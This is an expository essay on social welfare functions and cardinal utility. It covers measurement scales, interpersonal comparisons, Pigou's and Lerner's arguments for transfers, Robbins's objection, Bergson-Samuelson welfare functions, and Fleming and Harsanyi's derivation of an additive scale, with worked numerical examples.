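# Cardinal Welfare and Social Welfare Functions: Measuring Individual Utilities and Adding Them Up

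## What it takes to measure welfare and add it across people

A social welfare function ranks outcomes for a group of people using a number for how well each person fares. Economists use such functions to compare tax systems, health programmes or divisions of income when some people gain from a change and others lose. The best-known example, the utilitarian sum, adds up everyone's numbers and ranks outcomes with larger totals higher. Other rules multiply the numbers, give extra weight to gains for the badly off, or use only the worst-off person's number.

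Anyone who proposes a social welfare function should explain where the numbers come from, what makes one person's number comparable with another's, and why this rule should combine them. Each question needs its own answer. For example, a survey might track both Ann's and Bob's satisfaction very well over the years without showing whether a seven from Ann means the same as a seven from Bob.

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person, whatever number anyone uses to record it. Utility is a number that represents a person's preferences or well-being. Many economists use the two words interchangeably, which is harmless only if the numbers track well-being.

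### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Suppose someone likes bananas best, then strawberries, then coconuts. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 record this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Utility is ordinal if the numbers convey only this order. Any increasing transformation (one that keeps larger numbers larger) then preserves that information.

Adding ordinal numbers gives arbitrary results. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, give the example of surveys in which people rate their own health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor. Statisticians commonly code these answers as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be just as valid because only the order of the grades matters. On the usual coding, two people in very good health have a total of 8, while a pair with one person in excellent health and one in fair health has a total of 7. On the other coding,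 the totals are 8 and 12, so the ranking of the pairs reverses even though nobody's health has changed.

With cardinal utility, differences between the numbers also have meaning. Temperature is the usual comparison. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. Similarly, one can replace a cardinal utility u with au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. The choice of a sets the unit, and the choice of b sets the zero point. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. The ratio stays the same because b cancels when one subtracts and a cancels when one divides. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. A cardinal scale can therefore show that Ann gains twice as much from one change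 as from another, but not that she is twice as well off in one outcome as in another, which would require a fixed zero.

### Why a sum needs a common unit

Adding utilities across people requires more than a good cardinal scale for each person. Suppose Ann has utility 3 in outcome x and 1 in outcome y, while Bob has 0 in x and 1 in y. Outcome x has the larger total, 3 to 2. Measuring Bob's utility in a unit one third the size triples his numbers. This is a permitted transformation, with a = 3 and b = 0, so it changes nothing about Bob, but y now has the larger total, 4 to 3.

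| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |
| Bob, in the smaller unit | 0 | 3 |
| New total | 3 | 4 |

If Ann loses two of her units in a move from x to y and Bob gains one of his, the total rises only if one of Bob's original units is worth more than two of Ann's. Neither person's scale gives that exchange rate, so someone has to supply it.

Changing the zero points, by contrast, does not affect the ranking, because adding 100 to both of Bob's numbers adds 100 to both totals. The utilitarian sum therefore requires comparing gains and losses between people but not levels of welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. One can rank x and y by their totals without knowing whether Ann or Bob is better off.

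### A cardinal scale from gambles

Asking people to rank fruit yields only an order. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more than an order from preferences between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the method with the fruit-lover above. Her best outcome, a banana, gets the number 1, and her worst, a coconut, gets 0. The strawberry's number is the chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as a strawberry for certain. If that chance is 50 per cent, the strawberry gets 0.5. If it is only 10 per cent, she evidently likes bananas much more than strawberries, and the strawberry gets 0.1.

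The result is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. It exists only for people whose preferences over prospects (gambles, with sure things as a limiting case) meet four conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: she can compare any two prospects, so that one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
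- Independence: if A is better than B, then A mixed with some chance of C is better than B mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another such gamble is worse than B. No outcome is so good or so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The theory also needs the assumption that if the prize of one gamble is a ticket for another, a person cares only about the overall chances.

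Continuity guarantees that a matching chance exists. Independence allows one to replace a prospect inside a larger gamble with an equally good one, so a gamble's utility equals its expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a strawberry has utility 0.6 and an apple 0.2, and a coin toss decides between them. The strawberry is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, and the apple is as good as a 20 per cent chance. Replacing each prize with its equivalent turns the coin toss into a 40 per cent chance of a banana (half of 60 plus half of 20), so its utility is 0.4. Someone who satisfies the axioms therefore always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

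The choice of bananas and coconuts as endpoints was arbitrary, because gambles determine everything about the scale except its unit and its zero. Suppose grapes are better than bananas and lemons are worse than coconuts, and we rebuild the scale with grapes at 1 and lemons at 0. If coconuts are now at 0.2 and bananas at 0.7, every new number is half the old one plus 0.2, and the strawberry moves from 0.6 to 0.5. This is the earlier formula au + b, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. The same formula implies that grapes are at 1.6 and lemons at −0.4 on the old scale, so the method doesn't need a best or a worst outcome.

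Expected utility theory describes behaviour imperfectly. People in laboratory experiments sometimes make choices that no expected utility function can represent, and most rival theories of choice under risk drop or weaken the independence axiom. The theory's defenders usually offer its axioms as standards for reasonable preference, and they serve the same role in arguments about social welfare.

### From utility to well-being

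Even if a person obeys every axiom, equal steps of her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility may not be equal steps of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a person whose utility is the square root of her well-being. Five units of well-being for certain give her a utility of about 2.24. A coin toss between ten units and none gives her an expected utility of half of 3.16, or 1.58, so she prefers the certain five units, although the expected well-being is five either way. Her caution breaks no axiom, and the utility scale represents her preferences accurately. But on that scale the first unit of well-being adds as much utility as the next three together. Reading her utilities as amounts of well-being requires the extra premise that such caution is misplaced.

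Well-being may have no amounts until someone chooses a way of measuring it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves compares this to moving boxes in a warehouse. A mover can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, without knowing whether "twice the size" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out what some of the alternatives to gambles presuppose. In the person trade-off, a method from health economics, a state scores 1/4 if putting four people in it is as good as putting one person in a good state, with everyone else left in a neutral one. The method already assumes that value adds up across people, so its numbers can hardly be used to argue for adding. The time trade-off uses years instead of people. A state scores 1/4 if four years in it are as good as one year in a good state, which rules out diminishing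 returns to a longer life. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and Francis Edgeworth considered counting the smallest steps of pleasure a person can notice. On that method, someone with finer perception gains more well-being from the same rise in income. The method that assumes least is to rank changes as well as outcomes. If going from a neutral outcome to x is as good as going from x to a good outcome, x lies halfway between them. This method depends on whether people can make such judgements consistently.

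### Comparing one person with another

Most of this still concerns one person at a time. Ann and Bob can be put on one scale by giving each of them 1 for the best available outcome and 0 for the worst, but the totals then depend on which outcomes are available. If x and y are the only outcomes, Ann has 1 and 0, Bob has 0 and 1, and the totals tie, which is a third result for the same two people. Now add an outcome z that Ann dreads, at −5 on her original scale, and that Bob finds exactly as bad as x. This widens Ann's range, so y rises to 0.75 for her and beats x by 1.75 to 1 in total. The ranking has changed even though nobody wants z and neither person has changed their mind about x or y.

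The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a moral objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman to comparing people by how far they get what they most want. One person may be fully satisfied by cheap food and another only by caviar, and it is not obviously fair to count the two as equally well off. The overall difficulty of comparing people depends on what well-being is. If it is felt pleasure, accessible only to the person who feels it, comparisons are hard to justify. If it consists of objective goods, outsiders can at least observe whether Ann has more of them than Bob, but somebody must still defend the choice of goods and their weights.

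### Welfarism and the Pareto principle

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, formalize these rules. They start with a set of alternatives, each a full description of everything that matters to the society, and a utility function for each member. The social welfare function takes all these utility functions together and returns a single ranking of the alternatives that is complete and transitive in the same sense as before.

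Most social welfare functions are welfarist, meaning that they rank alternatives only by individual utilities. If x gives Ann and Bob utilities of (3, 0) and y gives them (1, 1), the ranking doesn't depend on whether x and y are tax laws or holidays, or whether one of them involves breaking a promise. Liberty and autonomy count only to the extent that they make people's lives go better. Blackorby and Bossert therefore want the utilities to reflect a broad conception of well-being.

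Their main argument for welfarism is that two alternatives should count as equally good if each person is equally well off in both. Otherwise a society might go to some trouble to bring about an "improvement" that benefits no one. This condition is called Pareto indifference. A function that satisfies it must be welfarist throughout if it can also handle every possible combination of utilities over at least three alternatives and ranks any two of them using only the utilities in those two.

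Morreau and Weymark object that this standard formulation leaves out the scale. For example, a rule might rank outcomes by total well-being unless someone falls below a floor of 30, in which case it favours the worst-off person. Two people have (40, 70) in x and (50, 50) in y, so x wins by 110 to 100. If everyone's well-being halves, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), y wins because its worst-off person does better. If we then measure these halved levels in a unit half as large, the numbers are again (40, 70) and (50, 50). A function that receives only numbers has to rank x first again, although both people are as badly off as they were before the change of unit. Morreau and Weymark therefore define welfarism over utilities together with the scales that give them meaning. Their repair seems right, and it applies to any rule with a threshold.

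The Pareto principle goes beyond Pareto indifference by holding that an outcome is better if someone is better off and no one is worse off. A weaker version applies only when everyone is better off. Neither version requires comparisons between people, and few principles in welfare economics have wider support, but in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen presented a case against the Pareto principle. In his example, Prude would most like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would otherwise like to read it himself. If each has the final say over his own reading, Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, and nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. Yet both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks that outcome higher and the ranking is circular.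 Some critics reply that Sen misdescribes what a right is, and others that meddlesome preferences should not count. The example also has less force if the utility numbers stand for well-being, since what Lewd reads in private may affect Prude's life only by going against his wishes.

The Pareto principle gives no ranking when people's interests conflict, as they do between x and y, and Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem leaves little hope of a satisfactory rule that uses only each person's separate ordering. Comparable numbers allow many rules, but these disagree. If the original figures for Ann and Bob are comparable in every respect, including their zero points, the sum favours x by 3 to 2. The product favours y by 1 to 0, and so does a rule based only on the welfare of the worst-off person. Measuring Ann's and Bob's welfare more accurately would not settle the matter, because the three rules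 differ over how much a loss to her should weigh against a gain to him.

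## Pigou's case for transfers from rich to poor

Taxing the rich to help the poor makes some people worse off and others better off, so the Pareto principle cannot rank the result. Arthur Cecil Pigou (1920), in *The Economics of Welfare*, gave the classic argument that such a transfer usually raises total welfare. Pigou taught at Cambridge and wanted economics to help statesmen relieve poverty.

Pigou assumed, "more or less dogmatically" by his own admission, that welfare consists of states of consciousness, perhaps along with the relations between them, and that there can be more or less of it. Aldrich (2023), in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend*, points out that Pigou's earlier *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) equates welfare with good, and that Pigou took right action to mean choosing the greater good. On this view, showing that a policy increases total welfare is already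 a moral case for it.

### Economic welfare and the national dividend

Pigou wanted something measurable, so he restricted himself to economic welfare, the part of welfare that can be measured, directly or indirectly, in money. He conceded that it has no sharp boundary, since "can" might mean "can easily" or "can with violent straining".

Money measures how strongly people desire things, whereas Pigou cared about the satisfaction they get from them. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou (1951) notes that people sometimes desire things in the hope of satisfactions that never come, and he reserves the word "utility" for the satisfactions. Utility in his argument therefore measures well-being, understood as satisfaction, rather than preference. The 1920 edition of *The Economics of Welfare* treats the gap between desire and satisfaction as mostly unimportant, except when people choose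 between the present and the distant future.

He took another difficulty more seriously. A change might raise economic welfare but lower the rest of welfare by just as much. When the industrial revolution moved workers from their cottages into factories, it changed the quality of their lives as well as their output. Giving workers more control over their workplace might improve their lives even if it lowered economic welfare. Pigou's definitions do not rule out such cases, but he presumed that whatever raises economic welfare also raises welfare as a whole, unless there is specific evidence to the contrary.

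The national dividend, which economists now call national income, is the objective counterpart of economic welfare. Pigou included everything that people buy with money income, plus the benefit of living in a house one owns, but left out unpaid work. The dividend therefore falls when a man marries his housekeeper, even if she keeps doing the same work. Pigou called this a paradox but accepted it, because to avoid all such cases he would have needed a definition so wide that he could no longer use money as the measure.

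Three main propositions connect the dividend to economic welfare. In the 1920 edition, economic welfare generally rises if the dividend grows, if the poor receive a larger proportion of it, or if it varies less from year to year, provided the change does no damage in the other two respects. By the fourth edition (1932), the proposition about the poor concerned the absolute amount of real income they receive. If the dividend grows from 100 to 120 and the income of the poor grows from 30 to 33, the poor receive more income but a smaller proportion of the dividend, so only the later wording covers this case.

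### The transfer argument

The proposition about the poor rests on an argument about moving income from one person to another. Pigou states it in a single sentence about a rich man and a poor man "of similar temperament". Spelled out, it has four premises:

- Each extra pound adds less to a person's satisfaction the more pounds that person already has. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility.
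- The rich person and the poor person have a similar capacity for satisfaction, so that either would get about the same utility from a given income.
- Satisfactions add up across people, and a larger total is better.
- The transfer does not reduce the national dividend.

Diminishing marginal utility by itself concerns one person at different levels of income. The premise of similar capacity lets us treat two people as one person at two levels, so the pound the rich man loses meets a less intense want than the pound the poor man gains. Additivity then makes the transfer a social improvement, because the gain is larger than the loss. The last premise ensures that the poor man receives every pound taken from the rich man and that nobody else loses.

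A common formula for utility is the natural logarithm of income, though Pigou did not commit himself to any formula. With this one, an extra pound adds utility in inverse proportion to income, and doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of utility, about 0.69. An extra pound is therefore worth nine times as much to a person with an income of £10,000 as to a person with £90,000.

| | Poorer person's income (utility) | Richer person's income (utility) | Total utility |
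|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 (9.21) | 90,000 (11.41) | 20.62 |
| After a transfer of 10,000 | 20,000 (9.90) | 80,000 (11.29) | 21.19 |
| After equal division | 50,000 (10.82) | 50,000 (10.82) | 21.64 |

The first £10,000 transferred adds 0.69 to the poorer person's utility and takes only 0.12 from the richer person's. Further transfers keep raising total utility until the incomes are equal, because until then an extra pound is worth more to the poorer person.

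If capacities differ, so that the richer person gets k times as much utility from any given percentage rise in income, an extra pound is worth k/90,000 to the richer person and 1/10,000 to the poorer one. If k is 2, transfers raise the total until the richer person has twice the poorer one's income, at about 66,700 and 33,300. If k is 9, the original division already gives the largest possible total. If k is above 9, taking from the poorer person and giving to the richer one raises the total. So a transfer from rich to poor can raise the total without equal capacities, as long as capacities differ by a smaller factor than incomes do, but complete equality gives the largest total only if capacities are equal.

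Output may also fall, perhaps because people work less when they keep less of what they earn. If the two people again have equal capacities and utility is logarithmic, an equal division of a smaller total is still better than the original division as long as each person ends up with more than 30,000, since 30,000 times 30,000 equals 10,000 times 90,000. Society could therefore lose up to 40 per cent of its income before equal division did more harm than good. The smaller transfer, which takes 10,000 from the richer person, is worthwhile if the poorer person receives more than 1,250 of it. Pigou's condition that the dividend must not contract is thus stricter than is needed to raise total utility, and he devoted a later part of the book to cases in which the poor gain while the dividend shrinks. But the tolerable loss depends heavily on the logarithm. If marginal utility diminished more slowly,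 a much smaller loss would cancel the benefit.

### Pigou's defence of similar capacity

Pigou knew his opponents would attack the premise that rich and poor have a similar capacity to get satisfaction from income. He conceded that the case for transfers would be seriously doubtful if rich and poor were two races with different mental constitutions, and the rich were born able to get more from a given income. He also considered the less extreme view that upbringing has trained the rich to enjoy their money, while the poor would waste a sudden windfall on drink and excitement.

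Pigou replies that such waste is temporary. People adjust if the higher income lasts, and they may avoid the wasteful phase if their income rises gradually, for example through falling prices. Over a generation, education and experience develop the capacity to enjoy a larger income, so transfers themselves remove the difference in capacity that was used to argue against them. This is a good answer to an objection about acquired tastes, but it does not address lasting differences between individuals, such as a disability that limits what a person can do with money.

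Pigou added that part of the satisfaction of the rich comes from having more than other people, and that they would keep this part if all rich incomes fell together. A man who wants to own twice as many jewels as his rival is as pleased with ten to his rival's five as with a hundred to fifty. But Pigou also made an observation that weakens the case for transfers: welfare depends on what people consume, and a man with twenty times another's income may consume only five times as much. On a logarithmic scale, an extra pound of consumption would then be worth five times as much to the poorer man, rather than twenty.

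Pigou thought that British incomes made the case for transfers convincing even without this reasoning. Using estimates by the statistician Arthur Bowley for the years just before the First World War, he reckoned that the richest ninth of the population received nearly half of the national income. In four industrial towns that Bowley studied, 27 per cent of the children lived in families below the standard necessary for a healthy existence. With gaps this wide, even fairly large differences in people's capacity to enjoy income would not overturn the case for transfers. Pigou claimed his result only "within wide limits", which leaves open how far transfers should go.

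### Lerner's argument from ignorance

Abba Lerner, in *The Economics of Control* (1944), dropped the assumption of similar capacity. He argued that people differ in how much satisfaction they get from income, but that since nobody can tell who gets more, an equal division gives the highest probable total. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant".

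Suppose one of two people gets three times as much utility as the other from any percentage rise in income, and we have £100,000 to divide between them. On the logarithmic formula, the best division gives £75,000 to the person with the greater capacity and £25,000 to the other. Compared with equal division, this raises total utility by 0.52 if we pick the right person and lowers it by 1.67 if we pick the wrong one. If each is equally likely, the expected loss is about 0.58. The loss from a wrong choice is larger than the gain from a right one because marginal utility diminishes, so the extra money adds less utility for the person wrongly chosen than it would have added for the other.

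The economist Milton Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, thought the appeal to equal ignorance was loose and showed that it could be replaced by the assumption that income is statistically independent of capacity. Nobody knows each person's capacity, but if people were sorted into classes by capacity, every class would have the same average income. Everyone within a class has the same utility function, so equalising incomes there raises total utility, as in Pigou's argument. Since the classes have the same average income, equalising incomes within each class equalises them throughout society.

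The repaired proof still assumes that total income does not depend on how it is divided. Lerner recognised that this is false and accepted a compromise between equality and incentives. The proof also assumes that each person's satisfaction depends only on his own income, which excludes the rivalry among the rich that Pigou appealed to. The independence assumption is questionable too, because people who get more out of money may work harder to earn it.

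Friedman's main objection was to the goal of maximising total satisfaction. He supposed that someone could measure people's capacities to enjoy income and found a hundred Americans so efficient at it that the largest total required giving each of them ten thousand times as much as the next most efficient person. If Lerner would reject this division, Friedman concluded, equality matters more to him than total satisfaction does. The example shows that Lerner's case for equality depends on not knowing people's capacities, though it doesn't undermine his proof, which concerns what to do without that knowledge. Anyone who finds the hundred fortunes unjust needs a different rule for combining utilities.

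Lerner's argument also assumes that comparisons of different people's satisfactions have a meaning and that the resulting numbers can be added. This is the first assumption on Friedman's list. Meade stresses that Lerner's conclusion holds even though we cannot make such comparisons directly, but there must still be a fact about how two people's capacities compare, even if we don't know it.

### Robbins and the status of comparisons

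Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, had already questioned that assumption in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). A person's choices are evidence of how he ranks his own options, but not of whether his satisfaction is larger or smaller than someone else's, and neither person can make that comparison by introspection. An economist who argues from diminishing marginal utility to the benefits of redistribution therefore adds a premise that he cannot verify through economic science.

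In a 1938 comment, Robbins recalled a story about a Brahmin who heard an explanation of Bentham's utilitarianism and replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not share this view, but he saw no way to refute it scientifically. He thought the belief that people have equal capacities for happiness came from ethics.

Later writers often credit Robbins with the stronger claim that comparisons between people are meaningless or that economists must never make them. Mises Wire points out that Robbins did not rule them out as meaningless, although its Austrian school of economics does reject them. He described his own politics as a provisional utilitarianism that counts each person equally. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins (1938) called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". He argued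 that anyone who recommends a transfer on Pigou's grounds should say that the recommendation includes a judgement from outside economics.

So Pigou's conclusion can survive the objection, though not as a finding of economics alone. But comparisons between people may not all be value judgements. If satisfactions are states of consciousness, as Pigou held, there may be a fact about whose is greater, and the problem is finding evidence for it. Robbins was right that market choices do not provide this evidence, but other behaviour, people's circumstances and their own reports might.

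Many economists nevertheless tried to do without comparing people's utilities. *Values in Economic Science* dates this programme, known as the New Welfare Economics, to 1939. Its best-known tool is the compensation test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers. Some governments have since returned to Pigou's reasoning by giving more weight to gains for people on low incomes.

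### A welfare function of any form

Abram Bergson offered a different reply in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed it in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). If ranking outcomes for a whole society requires value judgements, economists can state those judgements openly and work out what follows from them. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, reconstruct the proposal. It begins with a function E that assigns a number to every allocation, meaning every full account of who gets which goods and does which work. Only the order of these numbers matters. If E also satisfies the Pareto principle and Pareto indifference, one can write it as

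E(x) = W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)),

where each U represents one person's preferences and W increases with each of them. Pigou's sum is a special case, but Bergson denied that facts alone could establish it.

The utilities here can be purely ordinal, because W changes along with them. Suppose an observer ranks divisions of income by the product of two people's incomes. If each person's U is income, W is a product. If U is instead the logarithm of income, which puts each person's options in the same order, W has to become a sum to keep the ranking of divisions the same, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The value judgement lies in the ranking E, and the split into W and U is a matter of convenience.

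Bergson and Samuelson were less clear about whether their function compares people. Samuelson wrote that choosing among Pareto-optimal positions requires comparisons of utility, but elsewhere he insisted that ordinal preferences were enough. Fleurbaey and Mongin resolve the conflict by noting that one can compare people's economic positions without comparing their satisfactions. In one of their examples, each person's share is measured against the total stock of goods. Say there are 10 loaves and 10 bottles of wine. Ann finds her bundle exactly as good as 6 loaves and 6 bottles, and Bob finds his exactly as good as 4 and 4. The allocation's score is the smaller of the two shares, 40 per cent, and allocations with higher scores are better. The calculation uses only Ann's and Bob's separate preferences, yet by this measure Bob is in greater need, even though he might be happier than Ann.

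This rule has no dictator, and Arrow's theorem does not exclude it. The theorem covers only rules that rank two allocations solely by how people rank those two, and this rule also takes into account how people rank their bundles against shares of the total stock. Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that the theorem never refuted Bergson and Samuelson, contrary to what most economists came to believe.

But Bergson and Samuelson had secured only consistency. Samuelson held that "any possible opinion is admissible", so W could be a sum, a product or the utility of the worst-off person. The textbook by Boadway and Bruce (1984) explains that, at the best attainable point, the rate at which one person's utility can be exchanged for another's without changing W equals the rate at which the economy allows the exchange. Nobody can use this condition to find that point without first choosing W. Fleurbaey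 and Mongin therefore call the function useless for policy decisions in the form Bergson and Samuelson left it. In 1952 the economist Marcus Fleming tried to fill the gap by deriving an additive form from further conditions.

### The Pigou-Dalton principle

A modest restriction on W comes from Pigou's own example of a transfer. With more than two people, "less inequality" has no single meaning. Pigou showed that if everyone has the same utility function f, and incomes differ from their mean A by small amounts a₁, a₂ and so on, total satisfaction is approximately

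n f(A) + ½ f″(A)(a₁² + a₂² + …).

The first-order terms cancel because the deviations sum to zero, and f″ is negative because marginal utility diminishes. So a smaller spread around the mean gives a larger total, but only if the remaining terms are small. Hugh Dalton, another economist, objected that this inference is weak where many incomes lie far from the average. For example, incomes of 1,000, 14,500 and 14,500 have a smaller mean square deviation than incomes of 5,000, 5,000 and 20,000. But their total logarithmic utility is lower, at 26.07 against 26.94, because one person is so poor.

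The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle avoids the problem by applying to two people at a time. Under this principle, moving income from a richer person to a poorer one without loss improves the distribution if the gap between them narrows and nobody else's income changes. A sum of utilities satisfies the principle if everyone has the same utility function and marginal utility diminishes. The principle leaves many pairs of distributions unranked, including the two above, because no series of such transfers leads from either to the other.

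The same principle can be applied to utilities. Suppose two people have utilities of 4 and 10 on a common scale, and a change makes them 6 and 8 without affecting anybody else. The strict version ranks the change as an improvement, while the weak version requires only that it not make things worse. The utilitarian sum satisfies the weak version but not the strict one, because the total is 14 either way. Diminishing marginal utility doesn't change this result, because the utilities already reflect the fact that a pound is worth more to a poor person, and the sum counts each unit of utility equally, whoever receives it. A prioritarian rule, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, ranks 6 and 8 above 4 and 10.

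The principle for incomes and the principle for utilities can also conflict. If a richer person is seriously ill and worse off than a poorer person in good health, narrowing the gap in income may widen the gap in utility. Applying the principle to utilities therefore requires knowing who is better off and whether one person's gain equals the other's loss, which can't be determined from incomes alone.

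## Fleming's derivation of an additive welfare scale

Bergson and Samuelson let W take any form that respects the Pareto principle. Marcus Fleming, a British economist who later worked at the International Monetary Fund, narrowed the choice in *A Cardinal Concept of Welfare* (1952). He added the ethical condition that when a decision affects only two people, nobody else's position should influence it. Anyone who accepts this condition and a few milder ones must rank outcomes as if by giving each person a number and adding the numbers. Johannes Schmidt groups Fleming with William Vickrey, John Harsanyi and others who tried to revive utilitarian ethics within Bergson and Samuelson's framework.

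Pigou started with amounts of satisfaction and added them, but Fleming's derivation needs only each person's own ranking of the outcomes and the ranking of an evaluator who judges what is best for everyone. In this section, "utility" means a number derived from these rankings. A person's utility rises with her well-being, by an amount that reflects how much the evaluator thinks the improvement matters.

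### The five postulates

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, restated Fleming's conditions as Postulates A to E. In terms of an evaluator and three situations X, Y and Z, they are:

- A (asymmetry): if she prefers X to Y, she does not also prefer Y to X.
- B (transitivity of preference): if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
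- C (transitivity of indifference): if she is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, she is indifferent between X and Z.
- D (positive response): if some person prefers X to Y and nobody else prefers Y to X, she prefers X to Y.
- E (independence): if one person prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to X, and everyone else is indifferent, her ranking of X and Y depends only on how those two people fare.

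If indifference just means preferring neither option, postulate C rules out options that are too different to compare. Suppose the evaluator can't decide between a museum and a hospital, and still can't decide when the hospital gets one more bed. By C, she must then be indifferent between the hospital with the extra bed and the hospital without it, even though the extra bed is clearly an improvement.

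D is the Pareto principle, stated in terms of what people prefer. Harsanyi knew that people often choose badly, and he suggested that readers concerned about this could substitute the preferences people would have with perfect information, logic and care. One could even substitute the preferences people ought to have by some ethical standard, but he thought this would deprive the postulates of most of their individualistic meaning.

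E concerns two pairs of situations. Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about X and Y, and Cat is equally well off in both. In a second pair, X′ and Y′, Ann and Bob each find X′ as good as X and Y′ as good as Y. Cat is again equally well off in X′ and Y′, but she may be far better off in them than in X and Y. E requires the evaluator to rank X′ and Y′ in the same order as X and Y. E adds something to D only because Cat's position can change between the pairs. Harsanyi points out that if Cat also had to be indifferent between X and X′, and between Y and Y′, E would follow from D.

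Later writers call this condition separability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why Harsanyi saw it as an extension of the Pareto principle. If a choice affects only Ann and Bob, and they agree about it, the Pareto principle already lets their interests decide it. E lets their interests decide it even when they disagree, and gives no weight to any separate interests of the state or the culture. Both Fleming and Harsanyi stressed that a choice can affect someone without changing her income. If Cat minds that Bob has become richer than she is, the choice affects her too, so E does not apply.

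Harsanyi calls these postulates value judgements "of the second order", because they restrict the value judgements that a person may make about social welfare. Two evaluators can satisfy all five and still disagree about which policies are good whenever one person's gain is another's loss. Arrow's theorem does not rule out Fleming's result, because it concerns a rule that has to work for every possible set of preferences, whereas the postulates apply to one evaluator's ranking, given people's preferences as they are.

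### How the scale is built

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each have an income of £10,000 and care only about their own incomes. An evaluator ranks outcomes by the product of the three incomes. We don't know this, but we can ask her which outcomes she finds equally good. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the procedure with pieces of fruit, and it works the same way with money:

1. Choose a gain for Ann as a measuring rod, say a rise from £10,000 to £20,000.
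2. Ask which gain for Bob would be exactly as good as that gain for Ann. The evaluator answers that it would be a rise to £20,000. This is Bob's first step.
3. Now suppose Ann and Bob both have £20,000. Ask how far Bob's income would have to rise to make up for putting Ann back to £10,000. The answer is £40,000, which is the end of Bob's second step. Repeating the question gives £80,000, then £160,000.
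4. Use Bob's first step to measure Ann's further gains. If both have £20,000, Ann's income would have to rise to £40,000 to make up for putting Bob back to £10,000. This is Ann's second step.
5. Measure Cat's steps against Ann's rod in the same way as Bob's.

Each person's utility is the number of steps she has taken from the starting point. The evaluator can compare outcomes by adding up these steps. Incomes of (20, 80, 10), in thousands of pounds for Ann, Bob and Cat, amount to 1 + 3 + 0 steps, and incomes of (40, 20, 20) amount to 2 + 1 + 1. Both totals are 4, so the outcomes are equally good. The product of the three incomes is also the same in both outcomes, at 16,000. If an income falls between two steps, we start again with a smaller rod.

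An evaluator who ranks outcomes by total income would give different answers to the same questions:

| Utility | Income if the evaluator multiplies | Income if the evaluator adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 1 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| 2 | £40,000 | £30,000 |
| 3 | £80,000 | £40,000 |
| 4 | £160,000 | £50,000 |

For the first evaluator, each step takes twice as much money as the one before. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk expect steps to grow this way because of diminishing marginal benefit.

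### Why it takes three people

Counting steps works only if a step is worth the same wherever it occurs. The procedure did not check this directly. For example, it never compared Ann's second step with Bob's second step. If the steps add up, two steps for Ann and one for Bob must be exactly as good as one for Ann and two for Bob. With Cat's help, one can prove this from the postulates:

| Ann | Bob | Cat | Why this row is as good as the one above |
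|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Bob's first step and Cat's first step both match Ann's rod |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Ann's second step matches Bob's first by definition |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Bob's second step matches Ann's first by definition, and Ann's first matches Cat's |

In each move, two people exchange a step and the third stays where she is. Separability guarantees that the exchange leaves the outcome equally good whatever the third person's level. For instance, we compared Ann's second step with Bob's first when Cat had only her starting income, but we used the result when Cat was one step up. By transitivity, the first row is then as good as the last. Repeating such exchanges can move all the steps in any outcome to a single person without making the outcome better or worse. Any two outcomes then differ only in how many steps that person has, and by D more steps are better.

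If only Ann and Bob exist, there is no third person to hold a step while the other two trade. E also imposes no restriction, because it limits how the evaluator may respond to changes in other people's positions and there are no other people. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, note that separability for two people already follows from the Pareto principle.

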